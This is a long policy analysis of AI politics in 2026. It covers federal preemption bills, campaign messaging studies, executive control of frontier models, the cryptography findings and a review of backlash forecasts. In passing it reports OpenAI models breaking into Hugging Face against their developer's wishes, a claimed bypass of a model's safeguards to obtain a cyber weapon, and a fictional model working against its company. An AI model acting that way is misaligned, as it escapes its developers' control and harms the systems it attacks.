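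Some critics exaggerated the draft's reach. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said it traded away existing child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". The draft did offer audits in return, and according to Tech Times it let states go on enforcing their civil rights, labour, copyright and consumer privacy laws. But it would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Artists can use these summaries to find out whether a company copied their work, and they had not asked for the audits they would have got in exchange.

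Haworth's fear about child safety was reasonable too, because the line between developing a model and using it is hard to draw. Suppose a state bars chatbots from helping a child plan self-harm. A company could comply by filtering the chatbot's replies or by retraining the model. If filters worked badly, the company could argue that the state was really regulating development, and a court might agree.

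### How the FRONTIER Act changed the bargain

The sponsors answered much of this in July. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) narrows preemption to state rules on frontier safety, so states could still protect children from AI. California's law on training data would probably survive too, because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

These changes helped parents and artists, but not people worried about catastrophe. The only state laws the bill still overrides are those on frontier safety, and it would now override them permanently because the three-year limit has gone. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the narrower scope but pointed out that preemption would begin at once, while the market for private assessors would take years to set up. Even the rules for licensing assessors would not be due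 until 180 days after the bill became law. Carson's group also objected that whistleblowers, whom the June draft had promised to protect, would have no way to report violations.

The clause may still cover more than its sponsors intend. It stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers but doesn't give a baseline for what counts as new. Carson feared that courts could apply it to state laws protecting patients and consumers. The AFL-CIO's objection also still applies, because Shuler opposed any preemption of state rules on development.

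A concession is worth making only if it wins more support than it loses. Suppose 55 senators favour a frontier AI bill that needs 60 votes. If preempting state laws attracts eight senators who dislike a patchwork of rules but drives away ten who want to protect those laws, support falls to 53. The concession can also make later bills harder to pass, because an ally who has lost something in one deal will be slower to help with the next.

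A bill can directly compensate allies who would lose from it, as the 1962 trade law did for displaced workers. It can also delay preemption until the federal audits are running, which would address Carson's complaint about timing and come close to meeting Steinhauser's test. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would avoid the problem by letting states pass stronger laws, but companies would then gain little from the bill and have more reason to fight it. A coalition that protects every member from any loss may therefore need much more public pressure to succeed.

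### Which messages recruit whom

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should start by talking about jobs and children rather than extinction. Its evidence comes from two separate surveys.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group where two of the researchers work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. To find likely recruits, the researchers asked everyone to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposed statements. They then used a statistical model to sort people with similar answers into 20 segments, and recommended two of these as priorities:

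- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated, use AI eagerly and often join protests. Most have mid-level office jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
- **World Guardians**, about 31 million people, are richer, somewhat older and socially progressive. They worry less about their own jobs than about society and future generations, and 60 per cent think there is too little regulation of AI.

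World Guardians and Tech-Positive Urbanites together make up roughly a tenth of adults in the five countries. Both segments contain people who already take part in politics, so they are promising volunteers. But World Guardians lean left and Tech-Positive Urbanites sound like office workers in Democratic cities, so neither is an obvious source of the Republican votes that a federal law needs.

The test of messages covered only the United States. On 20 and 21 October 2025 the researchers showed 1,063 people 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four and picked the messages in each set that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst. The messages about children also varied least in their appeal, so a campaigner who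 uses that theme is less likely to choose a bad one.

This method ranks messages well because people can't call them all persuasive. It can't show whether any message would make someone act, since one would come top even if all were useless. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, most people who said they would sign a petition never did. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give a further reason for caution about jobs, because participants cared about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

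The researchers also acknowledge that they tested few messages, studied only fairly rich democracies, and have no direct evidence for their explanation that people avoid thinking about death and ignore dangers they can't relate to themselves. The results are over a year old. They predate the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation, which may have made talk of extinction easier to believe.

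Messages about weapons of mass destruction complicate their advice. These messages had modest appeal overall and worked mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The FRONTIER Act covers help with making such weapons as one of its catastrophic risks. A campaigner who needs support from Republican senators might therefore do better with a message about bioweapons than with the more popular one about jobs, and would not have to switch to catastrophic risk later.

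### Whether to ally with populists

The first argument for a broad alliance is its size. Few voters make AI a priority, and Trippenbach and colleagues think legislators won't defy the industry until more do. They compare AI with the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting political cause. They also argue that laws prompted by everyday harms can include measures that help against larger dangers. After a chatbot contributes to a teenager's suicide, for example, legislators might require tests before release, independent audits and company liability.

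*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* adds that hostility to AI can help even when it produces no law. Whistleblowers and journalists find it easier to speak up when they expect public support. Companies may promise more than they intend to do, but investors and regulators can hold them to those promises. The essay's example is BP, whose rebranding as "Beyond Petroleum" changed the company much less than environmentalists wanted, but the realistic alternative was no commitment at all.

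Opponents of such an alliance worry first that it will bring the wrong rules. California's law on companion chatbots supports this worry, because it requires no audits. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns could get no further than age limits or symbolic bans, and say that the wider rules will follow only if campaigners deliberately push for them. Leicht has argued against building a popular movement for AI safety at all, partly because safety organisations couldn't control what it asked for.

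Some allies also disagree with safety campaigners about basic facts. A commenter on the essay says many critics of AI consider superhuman AI a myth that companies spread to sell their products. Someone who believes that has little reason to support audits for catastrophic risk and may see them as free advertising. The same commenter fears that badly informed attacks on AI art push people into supporting faster development. The essay's author replies that the forum for such people had only about 13,000 members, which suggests the effect is small.

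Polarisation is a greater danger. In the late 1990s similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun, but by 2008 the gap between them was more than 30 points. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) as a success in drawing attention to climate change. It came out while the gap was growing, and Gore had run for president as a Democrat. The film may not have caused the split, but a campaign can win attention while its cause loses support in one party. The Guardrails Alliance takes that risk when it presents AI rules as resistance to Trump.

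A few people have also used violence. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre and left a note opposing data centres. The same week a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors said the man they charged had written about AI driving humanity extinct. The second attack suggests that populist allies would not be the only source of violence, since the safety movement itself warns of extinction. Any coalition would need to condemn such attacks quickly, because a single killing could give wavering legislators a reason to stay away.

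An ally is worth a concession if it can bring in votes the coalition lacks. Democrats will control both chambers from January and mostly favour stricter rules already, so another progressive group would add little in the Senate. Parents' groups and populist conservatives can reach Republicans. In return for their support, they seem to want Congress to leave state child safety laws alone, which the FRONTIER Act already does. Safety groups could agree to that without giving up anything they want.

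## Whether a crisis would bring regulation, secrecy or acceleration

Even if a coalition agreed on a bill, the president might already have dealt with the crisis on his own. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced two of the world's most capable AI models off the market without asking Congress for anything.

A government can respond to an AI crisis in three main ways. It can pass a public law that binds developers and that courts can apply. It can leave control to the executive, with security agencies deciding case by case, often in secret. Or it can push companies to build faster to stay ahead of a rival, which for the United States means China. Governments can mix the three, but only the first is what supporters of AI rules have been asking for.

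### Securitisation

Securitisation means treating an issue as a matter of national security, which moves decisions from legislatures to the executive and its agencies. The political scientist Ole Wæver coined the term and developed the idea with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts that this justifies emergency measures. The threat need not be real. They thought securitisation usually showed that ordinary politics had failed.

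A government can calm or prevent public alarm without passing a statute. It can set up a task force or have a model withdrawn, which suggests that someone is in charge and lets legislators say the problem is being handled. It can also use secrecy to keep people from becoming alarmed. Culpepper's quiet politics depends on voters not paying attention, but a security agency can classify the facts so that even attentive voters don't learn them.

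At the end of September, President Trump hosted the heads of AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026). The announcement came a month before the election and included a promise of outreach to consumers and religious organisations, so public anxiety was probably one reason for it. It doesn't seem to have calmed many people. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly six in ten voters said Trump and Congress were not taking the threat seriously, and the share of Americans who told Navigator that AI should be a priority kept rising.

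### The argument for building faster

The case for acceleration after a crisis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The crisis shows that AI is powerful.
2. A rival will use that power.
3. Restraint at home does not restrain the rival.
4. Therefore the country should build faster.

The first premise leaves out whether anyone controls the power. OpenAI's models showed considerable skill when they broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not wanted them to. A general would not order more of a long-range missile that sometimes picks its own target.

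The second premise is hard to deny, but it can count against building faster, because a rival may get the technology by stealing it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that some American intelligence officials feared China would take the AI companies' work on breaking encryption and finish it. If theft is that easy, faster research at American companies also speeds up China's progress. The remedy would be better security at the companies, which a law could require.

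The third premise is the strongest, especially for discoveries that anyone with enough skill and computing power could repeat. But a country can regulate its own developers and hold back its rival at the same time. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that if the United States kept its chips, chip-making equipment, cloud services and models away from China, its lead would grow and it could regulate AI at home without falling behind. His plan depends on controls that work, and smugglers and Chinese chip designers will keep trying to get around them.

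The Chinese government also has its own reasons for restraint. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and a safety framework that Chinese officials published in 2024 lists loss of control among the dangers. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two governments that both fear losing control of AI might prefer joint restraint to a race if each could check what the other was doing. So far neither has a reliable way to check, and fear of an accident would not necessarily stop either from racing.

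Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if safety rules would slow the leader by enough to matter, and many would not. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead and officials take 30 days to test each model before release. The company can train its next model while officials test the current one, so the delay does not build up with each release, and the lead in released models stays at about eight months. A moratorium on training, by contrast, could let the rival catch up completely.

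Building faster also carries risk. Suppose it cut the chance that China gets a decisive AI system first from 30 to 20 per cent, but raised the chance of a catastrophic loss of control from 5 to 10 per cent. It would then be worth doing only if a Chinese victory were more than half as bad as the catastrophe. People who disagree about acceleration often disagree about these numbers, which nobody can measure.

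### Sputnik

The classic example of acceleration is the American reaction to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. The launch alarmed the public because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to an American city. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings the next month. Within a year the Pentagon had a new agency for advanced research, and Congress had created the space agency NASA and passed a large programme of aid for scientific education. Public alarm led to laws that funded more technology and put no limits on the companies building American rockets.

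Secrecy made the alarm worse. President Eisenhower had reconnaissance photographs that gave him reason to doubt the Soviet lead in missiles, but he would not reveal them. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing a "missile gap", though the United States turned out to have been well ahead. When only the security agencies know how far along a rival is, voters can't tell whether the case for a race is sound.

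The American reaction to Sputnik is a poor guide to how the United States would respond to an accident caused by its own AI. Sputnik was a Soviet satellite that worked as intended and hurt nobody, so building something better was a natural response. If an American model shut down an American hospital, building a more capable one would not reassure many people.

### The June order and the June letter

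On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). It required agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic spying, would decide which models counted as "covered". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. An earlier draft, which Trump had declined to sign, allowed 90 days. The order expressly ruled out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

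He had little choice about that last point, because a compulsory scheme would have needed either an existing statute or a new one, as the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out. But the order did create a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, which a compulsory scheme would need, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* noted. The test was narrow, and officials who measure hacking ability won't necessarily notice that a model deceives its developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety towards security against outside threats.

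Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

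The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method found only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the letter gave no details of the danger. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over the military's use of its models. Transformer's newsletter commentary *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that punishing the company mattered more than safety.

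The legal basis for the controls was also doubtful. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is released. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model itself. Commerce also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. A software company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls by the end of June, and the models returned on 1 July.

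The letter influenced other developers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. By early August officials had reportedly finished the "voluntary" framework but would not publish it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the liberal Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, both concluded that companies now needed permission in practice. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, also called the arrangement de facto licensing and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

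The June letter was nearly as strict as a power to block a release, which voters in several polls would probably support. But there is no sign that voters brought the letter about. Officials had been alarmed since April by the hacking abilities of an earlier Mythos model, and a complaint from one company's partner seems to have prompted the letter. It bound Anthropic but set no standard for other developers, and a single official could withdraw it as quickly as it was issued.

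### The cryptography findings

The executive had even more control over discoveries that became public in December. AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had promptly told the government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods.

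VandeHei writes that the companies and the administration had privately discussed cryptography research since the summer, and that the administration asked the companies to pause it, though it was unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times story that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency. The NSA has since disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei also reports that the government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, officials are already using a power that Congress has failed for months to agree on.

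Some of this secrecy is ordinary good practice. Researchers who find a security flaw normally tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. Anthropic had published similar work in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), when the attacks did not affect any system in use, but it became secretive when later attacks did. It is unusual, however, that security officials helped decide what the public would learn and may have tried to stop the research itself.

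Voters could not have influenced any of this before December because they did not know about it. Once they did, officials mainly tried to calm public opinion. On 2 December, officials issued one notice describing a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information and another reporting no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found*, 2026). The conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and by the weekend the government and the companies were coordinating statements to ease people's fears (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

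Intelligence officials also reversed the usual argument about China, apparently wanting American companies to slow down because China might steal the results. The companies replied that theirs were not the only research laboratories, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Rivalry with China can therefore create demand for restraint, but only for secret restraint, which does nothing to bring about a public law.

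### How much the mention of China changes opinion

Most American voters do not put the race with China ahead of safety, though politicians who want to build faster need them to. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80 per cent of Americans chose keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and 9 per cent chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. That question did not mention China, but a majority still preferred stricter rules when the Change Research poll mentioned China a year later.

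Support may have been lower in the second poll because it mentioned China, but the two questions differ in too many other ways to tell. A pollster could measure the effect by mentioning China to a random half of respondents. If opinion started at Gallup's figures, mentioning China would have to move about 35 per cent of all respondents from favouring rules to favouring speed to produce a tie. A single message rarely has so large an effect, and even the long article about Cambridge Analytica had a much smaller one.

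An older experiment suggests the effect could still be substantial. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. This result is a better guide to support for military AI than to views on safety tests for commercial models. A voter who wants the Pentagon to move quickly may still want OpenAI to be careful.

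*A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (Lissner, 2026) describes meetings in late 2025 with more than 300 Americans from 29 states, who were asked about foreign policy but wanted to discuss AI. Many accepted that AI made the country stronger but worried more about their families, jobs and electricity bills. People who come to a meeting about America's role in the world are not typical, though one might expect them to care more than most about competing with China.

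None of these studies took place after a Chinese breakthrough or an attack that officials blamed on China. Either event could move opinion much more than a sentence in a questionnaire does.

### Which crisis brings which response

Two features of a crisis seem to matter most, namely who looks dangerous and who holds the evidence.

| Crisis | Who looks dangerous | Who holds the evidence at first | Most likely response |
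|---|---|---|---|
| Accident with an American model | An American company | The company and its victims | Public law, if enough people are hurt |
| Discovery of a dangerous ability | Anyone who could copy it | The developer and security agencies | Executive control |
| AI-assisted attack by a hostile state | A foreign government | Security agencies | Executive control, with some acceleration |
| Better model from a rival country | A foreign government | Almost everyone | Acceleration |

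Two events from 2026 suggest that the response to a crisis also depends on who hears about it first. Hugging Face announced its break-in publicly, so Congress could react within days, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported renewed calls for curbs on AI. The cryptography findings went to the government first, and Congress had no public event to respond to for months. The comparison is imperfect because publishing an attack on encryption could do real harm, while announcing a break-in mostly causes embarrassment.

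Incident reporting can help security agencies more than legislators if the reports stay confidential. A law could require a public summary within, say, 90 days, and allow an extension only if a judge agreed that publication would help attackers. Officials could still keep the details of a dangerous method secret, but they could not hide the incident itself for long.

Acceleration was the weakest of the three responses to the 2026 crises, though companies were still building as fast as they could. Its supporters mostly criticized executive control. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, warned that the June restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argued that they had hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. Both objections apply most strongly to sudden bans. A published testing rule would let customers plan, giving them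 less reason to switch to a Chinese model.

### Whether executive control leads to a law

Executive control can make legislation seem unnecessary. Legislators who would rather not fight the industry can repeat Trump's claim that existing powers are enough. Secret reviews may also prevent some of the accidents that would have put pressure on Congress. That would make the public safer but leave the country dependent on officials whom no outsider can check.

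It also changes what companies want. A developer that has lost its best product for 19 days may prefer rules with deadlines and a right of appeal to the risk of another letter, whereas one that expects no regulation will compare any bill with complete freedom. Anthropic asked for a transparent statutory process on the day it received the letter, though it had already favoured one. OpenAI said government control of access should not become the long-term default. By the end of June some in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

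Fear of abuse gives Democrats a further motive. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The center wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. The FRONTIER Act already has some of these protections, including a hearing and an expiry date for each order.

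But a law written in reaction to control by the executive branch might mainly limit the government. Congress could require officials to give reasons and go through a court hearing before blocking a model, without requiring developers to undergo audits. Industry would welcome such a law, and voters might mistake it for the regulation they had asked for.

The president is the main obstacle to a federal statute in any case. The arrangement lets him decide which models reach the market, and a statute would give part of that power to Congress and the courts, so he has more reason to veto a bill than he had before June. Until 2029, executive control probably makes a statute less likely, even though it has given both industry and Democrats more reason to want one. The next president may find it easier to sign one, especially after campaigning against secret deals with AI companies. From January,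 House and Senate committees can at least subpoena the framework and ask the NSA which models it has held back.

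## Published predictions of a backlash and how they have fared

People have been predicting a public backlash against AI since at least 2023. Most of these predictions are almost impossible to prove wrong because they include no date and no definition of a backlash.

"Voters will turn against AI" is not a checkable prediction because it lacks a date, a measure and a threshold. A checkable version would be "At least 10 per cent of Americans will name AI or technology when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem in January 2028". Predictions of this kind are often wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed, although the report had chosen the questions itself.

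"Backlash" can also mean that people dislike AI, rank it among the country's main problems, vote on it or get a law passed. They can dislike it without doing any of the rest. Bettors on Manifold, a site that uses play money, give about an 86 per cent chance that more Americans will see drawbacks than benefits in YouGov's last poll of 2026 (*What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*). In May, Manifold bettors gave only a 26 per cent chance that the federal government would impose any new safety requirement on AI companies this year.

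### Predictions of discontent

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made one of the earlier forecasts in his 2023 book *Techlash*. He expected rapid innovation and concentrated wealth, like those of the early twentieth century, to make the public demand regulation. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) endorses his forecast and adds that as people learn of AI's abuses, "the political tides will turn and people will demand action". Brookings also published Wheeler's book, so the two forecasts are not fully independent.

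Both predictions were right that people would want regulation. But a majority of likely voters already wanted regulators involved in AI when the Brookings article appeared in May 2025, so its prediction partly described existing opinion. Its claim that policymakers typically respond with new rules is bolder, but it sets no deadline. The article cites cars as one precedent, and Congress did not impose national safety standards on them until 58 years after Ford launched the Model T.

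The Financial Times newsletter *The coming rise of anti-AI populism* (June 2026) is more specific about what populists might propose. It suggests that slogans such as "human jobs first" and policies ranging from AI taxes to bans in particular sectors "may soon become widespread". This was a fairly safe guess, since Senator Elizabeth Warren had proposed taxing AI companies the month before. The newsletter also quotes Matt Gertken, a strategist at the investment research firm BCA, who thinks voters could mobilise after a single shocking event or gradually as discontent grows, a prediction that almost any backlash would fit.

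### The path of opinion in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month account of how AI might overtake people, gives the most precise forecast of AI's salience as a public issue. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, 25 per cent of the public approve of OpenBrain, the invented company leading AI development, and 60 per cent disapprove. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model seems to be working against the company, and 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress issues subpoenas, but even a backlash this large leads first to tighter control of the company by the administration, not to a statute.

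The approval figures already look plausible. McGuire cites a poll in which 26 per cent of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 per cent had negative ones, though this measures feelings about a technology rather than approval of a company. Polling is much further from the 20 per cent figure. An insider, Jacob Coxon, issued a public warning when he left Anthropic in September 2026, but technology reached only 1 per cent in Gallup's autumn figures. The comparison is loose because by October 2027 the fictional public has also seen AI take over much more office work.

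The scenario may also be running late. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's forecasts for 2025 with what had happened, and put progress on the measurable items at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If public opinion lagged to the same degree, the 20 per cent predicted for October 2027, 30 months after publication, would take about 46 months and arrive in February 2029, after the presidential election. But the grading covers only one year, and AI progress can speed up. AI Futures Project wants governments to take the danger seriously, which gives it a motive to predict alarm, but it has made its forecasts easy to check.

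### Predictions about the 2026 midterms

Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, made the most accurate of these predictions. In GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, from around March, he expected AI to be "background music" that amplified worries about the economy without dominating the campaign. He thought it would reach voters mainly through data centres, including their effect on electricity prices, and through the protection of workers. He was right about data centres. He also appears to have been right about AI's low rank, since 1 per cent of voters told Cygnal that AI had driven their vote. "Background music" is vague, but his forecast would have been wrong if AI had been voters' top concern.

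Sanders and Schneier predicted in the title of their March essay that AI would "Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters". NBC's exit poll on data centres supports the prediction but Cygnal's on AI does not, and the title specifies no measure that would decide between them. In May, Manifold bettors gave a 49 per cent chance that AI would be "a central issue" in the midterms, a question that somebody would also have to settle by judgement.

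In 2025 Leicht predicted that Democrats would be more likely than Republicans to turn against AI over jobs, though he acknowledged that he didn't know which Democratic message would work in the midterms. Democrats did campaign harder against the industry, but more over electricity bills than over jobs, and Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Greg Abbott turned against data centres too.

### Predictions about 2028

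McGuire makes the boldest prediction, that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 US presidential election. His main argument is that the abilities of the best models have been doubling about every four months, which would make them 250 times more capable by the election. The arithmetic is right, since 32 months contain eight doublings, but nobody knows how much more voters would care about AI as a result. He also doesn't say how to identify the most important issue. If the test were first place in Gallup's list, well over 20 per cent of respondents would probably have to name AI. McGuire wants officials to test models before release and to keep American technology from China, and he uses the forecast to argue that they should act now.

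Chaffetz (2026), a former Republican congressman, writes in *2028 election will be a referendum on our AI-dominated future* that AI "could be the biggest issue of 2028", but also makes the stronger claim that he expects every other issue to take a back seat to it. Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, expects the first "AI election", defined by how candidates propose to cope with the upheaval AI causes. That prediction is easier to fulfil, because candidates can publish plans that voters ignore. A Newsday column predicts that anti-AI grievance will reshape world politics "more than anything else in the coming years", which would be very hard to measure.

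David Plouffe, who managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, expects Vice-President JD Vance to break with Silicon Valley by early 2027. The prediction can be checked soon, but if Vance only criticised one company in a speech, people could disagree about whether he had broken with the industry. A clearer test would be whether he publicly backed a bill that most large developers opposed. Plouffe is also a Democrat and would benefit from a Republican split.

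Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said after the midterms that "we're just seeing the beginning of AI driving election cycles", according to Mills. Penniman gave no measure that could prove this prediction wrong.

| Author | Date | Claim | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler | 2023 | Innovation and concentrated wealth will make the public demand regulation | None | Right, but hard to fail |
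| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The leading developer has net approval of −35 per cent | July 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 20 per cent name AI as the top problem | October 2027 | Not yet due; far below |
| Brookings | May 2025 | "people will demand action" | None | Right, but already true |
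| Leicht | 2025 | Democrats are likelier than Republicans to turn against AI over jobs | None | Partly right |
| Chaffetz | February 2026 | Other issues will take a back seat to AI | 2028 election | Not yet due |
| Daponte-Smith | About March 2026 | AI will be "background music" | End of 2026 | Mostly right |
| Sanders and Schneier | March 2026 | AI will become a key issue for midterm voters | November 2026 | Right for data centres, doubtful for AI |
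| McGuire | Spring 2026 | AI policy "will be the most important issue" | 2028 election | Not yet due; far below |
| Financial Times | June 2026 | Anti-AI slogans and policies "may soon become widespread" | None | Partly right, but hedged |
| Plouffe | Before 2027 | Vance will break with Silicon Valley | Early 2027 | Not yet due |

Nobody in the table put a date on a federal law.

### Forecasting platforms

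Forecasting platforms post questions about laws and define in advance what will count. On Metaculus, volunteers submit probabilities and the site scores them. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people bet money on contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 per cent.

Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers 2026. For a yes, its rule, which Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* reproduces, requires a law or executive order that imposes at least one new safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI. Risk assessments, incident reporting and access controls are examples of such requirements. The Commerce Department's June letter, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, was neither a law nor an executive order. President Trump's June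 executive order probably doesn't count either, because participation was voluntary for developers. The federal government could therefore block a model's release without the answer becoming yes.

Kalshi's market on AI regulation counts only bills that have become law, according to the contract terms in *AILEGISLATION*. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a copy of the market on a cryptocurrency wallet's site, lists the restrictions that qualify. The law must forbid companies from making certain language-model products, limit how they train them, bar some uses or restrict trade in them with foreigners. A ban on Chinese chatbots would count, but a law that only required outside audits and incident reports apparently would not. Polymarket's *US enacts AI safety bill before 2027* would count a law that required human oversight of AI systems, though such a law could have little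 to do with frontier models.

Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* is the clearest example of a misleading title. The market counts a moratorium passed into law "anywhere in the United States", so a single state could settle it. In May its price implied a 93 per cent chance, and someone who saw only the title might have thought Congress was about to halt construction.

Two questions extend to 2028 or beyond. Metaculus (2025) asked whether the federal government would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, the last day of Trump's term, and counted regulations and executive orders as well as laws. Manifold asked whether AI would rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's list of problems in 2028. In recent years only 1% or 2% of Americans have usually named abortion, so AI may hardly need to rise.

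| Question | Deadline | Probability | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal safety requirement, by law or executive order (Metaculus) | End of 2026 | 21% | 26 July 2026 |
| Law restricting language-model products (Solflare's copy of Kalshi) | 1 January 2027 | 32% | March 2026 |
| AI safety law (Polymarket) | End of 2026 | 28% | May 2026 |
| Data centre moratorium anywhere in the country (Polymarket) | End of 2026 | 93% | May 2026 |
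| Mandatory safety checks, by law, regulation or order (Metaculus) | 20 January 2029 | 35% | August 2025 |
| AI level with abortion or higher in Gallup's list (Manifold) | 2028 | 60% | May 2026 |

All but the first of these figures predate the Hugging Face break-in, and all predate the election. Congress is stalled and less than four weeks of the year remain, so the chance of a federal law in 2026 is now surely much lower than any of the three prices implied.

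One such question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, has already expired. It ran on a crowd-forecasting site that the public can join, and asked whether such a law would be enacted before 1 January 2026. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the forecasters' consensus fell from about 4 per cent in May 2025 to 1 per cent in December, and no such law was enacted. The December forecast was easy to get right, but the May forecast was a good one, made when many commentators were already writing about a backlash.

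### Why forecasts of salience run high

Many forecasters see that people dislike AI and conclude that people will soon make it a priority. In Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, bettors gave a 69 per cent chance that more than 0.5 per cent of Americans would name technology in Gallup's polls in late 2025, and a 34 per cent chance that more than 2 per cent would. Very few people bet, so the odds are weak evidence of what informed people thought. But more than half a year later, technology answers of every kind still totalled less than 0.5 per cent.

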